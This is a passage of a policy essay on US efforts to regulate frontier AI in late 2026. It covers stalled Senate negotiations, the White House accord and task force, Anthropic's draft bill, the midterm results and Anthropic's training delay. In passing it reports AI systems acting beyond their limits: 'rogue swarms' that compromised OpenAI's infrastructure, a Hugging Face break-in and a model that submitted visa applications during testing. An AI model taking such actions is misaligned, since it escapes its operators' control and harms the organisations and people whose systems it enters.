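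California offers a more recent example of how long the later stages take. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two AI safety laws by 10 September, IAPP reported. One gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to designate independent organisations that will assess the risks of new frontier models. The other gives it until 1 January 2029 to set up a register of AI auditors. Those deadlines are almost 16 months and almost 28 months after signature, in a state that wanted to lead on the issue. A federal law with the first timetable would have to pass by the end of August 2027 to be ready for a danger arriving at the end of 2028. With the second timetable, it would have had to pass by the end of August 2026, before Hinton spoke.

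### The talks stall

Several hours before Hinton spoke at the briefing, Everett and Gold reported in Semafor's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the window for action before the midterms was "essentially shut". Kennedy told them that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably also in the lame-duck session.

The negotiations between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had been the main reason for hope. Gold had reported on 10 September that senators might introduce their bill as early as the following week, the week of the briefing, but they didn't. By 29 September the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said the two parties still hadn't agreed on the bill, so "any markup would have to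 be during a lame duck."

Senators who tried to bypass the committees did no better. On 30 September, Cruz alone blocked a bill from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting. By the next day, a Republican objection had also stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. The Senate could still pass bills quickly when no senator objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, notes that two of Warner's other bills passed, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency.

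Sanders had wanted a public hearing since the summer, and Hawley held one on 30 September. Hawley's subcommittee on disaster management heard testimony about AI, including Kokotajlo's. Hawley had already sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in and asked for answers by 1 October.

Kokotajlo told the senators that there had been several rogue swarms and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's infrastructure. METR could investigate only one of the incidents. Kokotajlo compared this to visiting Jurassic Park to look into one worker's death without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. Unlike the briefing, the hearing left a recording and written testimony that anyone can check. But the bipartisan bill was in the Commerce Committee, so a hearing in another committee, however good, could not bring it to a markup.

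### The White House accord

The White House moved faster than Congress. On 29 September, the day Semafor reported the standstill, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord covers systems far more ordinary than those Sanders wanted to ban.

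Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. That would be a considerable change for the president, who had called the danger a hoax two weeks before.

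Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, would lead it. A State Department spokesman said the task force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

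The task force adopted its charter in mid-October and told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The 120 days end in mid-February 2027 if counted from the charter's adoption. The instruction begins to address the reporting gap that the wiki episode exposed, but no federal statute requires such reports, so it is unclear what the task force could do to a company that did not report.

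### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Three provisions stood out:

- Evaluators would not need a licence.
- The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
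- The bill would override some state laws.

The second is a demanding test. As with an injunction under a duty of care, the company would hold most of the evidence. If Hinton is right that the danger begins when a company first runs a model, the government might not get that evidence until the model was already running. Still, the bill would give the government clear power to block a model.

The clause on state laws could matter sooner, because California had just enacted one. Anthropic said the clause's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The leak also showed how much supporters of AI regulation disagreed with each other. Amodei had asked in September for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, but safety advocates who agreed with him about the danger still disliked his company's bill.

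### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) wrote the morning after the election that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. He didn't think AI had decided many votes outside some local races, but he thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

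The most certain effect of the Democrats' midterm wins is on committees, whose chairs decide what gets a hearing. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, notes that Democrats will gain the power to issue subpoenas. In September, Blumenthal could only ask OpenAI for a list of its incidents, but a committee could demand one in 2027. House Democrats had been considering a select committee on AI before the election, although members of the committees that already handle AI might not want to give up jurisdiction.

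Passing a law is still hard. With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republican senators to end debate, assuming every Democrat agreed. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump keeps the veto. Overriding it would take 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone voted. Even on Hashim's highest numbers, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. That probably rules out the Sanders–Casar ban while Trump opposes it, and makes his view of any milder bill decisive.

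According to Newsroom America, Hashim expects Congress to pass a law on frontier models early in 2027 and thinks Trump could sign it. Congress could also discourage a veto by adding the law to the large defence bill it passes every year, which often includes unrelated measures. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) says the National AI Initiative Act, which mainly coordinates federal AI research, became law that way in January 2021. Trump had vetoed that year's defence bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto two days before its term ended.

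If Hashim is right and Trump signs a law at the end of March 2027, that would be within Hinton's year. If an agency then had 90 days to write the rules and companies had six months after that, the law would be fully working at the end of December 2027, three months after the year was up. With California's 16 months, that would move to the end of July 2028. Congress can meet the deadline if Hinton meant passing a law, but it would struggle if he meant having safeguards in operation.

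As of early December, no AI safety bill had become law, and the September proposals showed little sign of movement. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described AI bills as still in committee. Congress had passed other legislation, however. A photo caption in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes Trump signing a bipartisan act on affordability and jobs on 3 December.

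Preparations for the next Congress were further along. Democratic Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran were launching a House caucus on AI safety. A caucus is an informal group that can't approve a bill but can help members agree on one. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wanted a joint House-Senate committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Newsweek also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI.

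Thomas Massie, a departing Republican representative from Kentucky, doubted that any of this would matter, because AI companies fund politicians and help write the rules. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. But according to Newsroom America, Newton found that pro-AI super PACs got almost nothing in November for what they spent.

### Whether voluntary steps can stand in for law

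On 3 December the White House announced dates for the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each of the six companies agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

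The accord's first deadline comes quickly, 93 days after the signing, which is about as long as the AI Kill Switch Act would give an agency just to write its rules. The controls also address the right problem, the kind of unexpected access that occurred at Hugging Face. The White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post says they should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". If the companies apply the controls to internal tests, the accord could cover a case that the House bill seems to leave out.

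But hiring an auditor does not complete an audit, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but Congress put those auditors under an outside oversight board in 2002, after the collapse of Enron. AI auditors have no equivalent board yet. The AI companies are also setting their own "minimum internal standards", so an auditor might find that a company had followed its standards without being able to say whether they were any good.

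The pledges may have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is a leader of the task force, can act against companies that deceive the public. It has often used this power against companies that broke their published privacy promises. The risk of such action could deter a company from announcing an audit and quietly skipping it, though not from openly withdrawing the promise.

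PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes how Trump also changed his position, restoring a form of government review of frontier models 17 months after he scrapped an earlier one. A draft of the order gave the government 90 days with each model, but the final order gave it 30 after industry objected.

Companies have also acted on their own. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

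Kokotajlo had told the Senate in September that the companies "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet". His group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the new 42-day delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of its length. Such a small effect is plausible because competitors keep training their own models during the delay and Anthropic's researchers can keep making progress. If the effects of repeated delays simply added up, which they may not, Anthropic would need about twelve to postpone dangerous capabilities by a month.

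The estimate measures only the time gained. Anthropic said it delayed to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of work on them could reduce the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. The delay also weakens the claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone, although six weeks is a small sacrifice. A law that delayed every leading company by six weeks would presumably gain much more than three days, because nobody could use the time to catch up.

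Voluntary steps could also make a later law work sooner. In the 15-month illustration, companies need the last six months to comply. If they already had safety teams, auditors and working controls, and Congress required roughly the same things, the lead time would fall to nine months. For a danger arriving at the end of 2028, the latest start date would move from the end of September 2027 to the end of March 2028. But the accord might also delay a law, since a senator who doesn't want to vote on one can point to the accord as a reason to wait.

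### Whether the briefing caused any of this

None of these developments can be traced to the briefing, and most have other documented causes. According to IAPP, the negotiations between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were largely a response to Coxon's resignation. Hawley's investigation, the Sanders–Casar bill and Kennedy's kill switch were all under way before Hinton spoke. The task force's first action followed the visa applications, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Newton attributed the Democrats' victory mainly to prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, and identified anger at the administration's support for the AI industry as another strong theme.

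The White House accord came 13 days after the briefing, but it also followed two months of incidents, the chief executives' calls for a slowdown and the summit with Xi, so timing alone can't show which of these contributed to it. Senators from both parties had only one negotiation in which they might have acted on Hinton's warning right away, and it had stalled by the end of the month.

A private briefing usually works more slowly, by changing what a few senators think and whom they call for advice. Sanders later told CNN that people in the Senate were "beginning to wake up". If outsiders learn which senators attended, the votes in 2027 might show whether any of them changed their minds.
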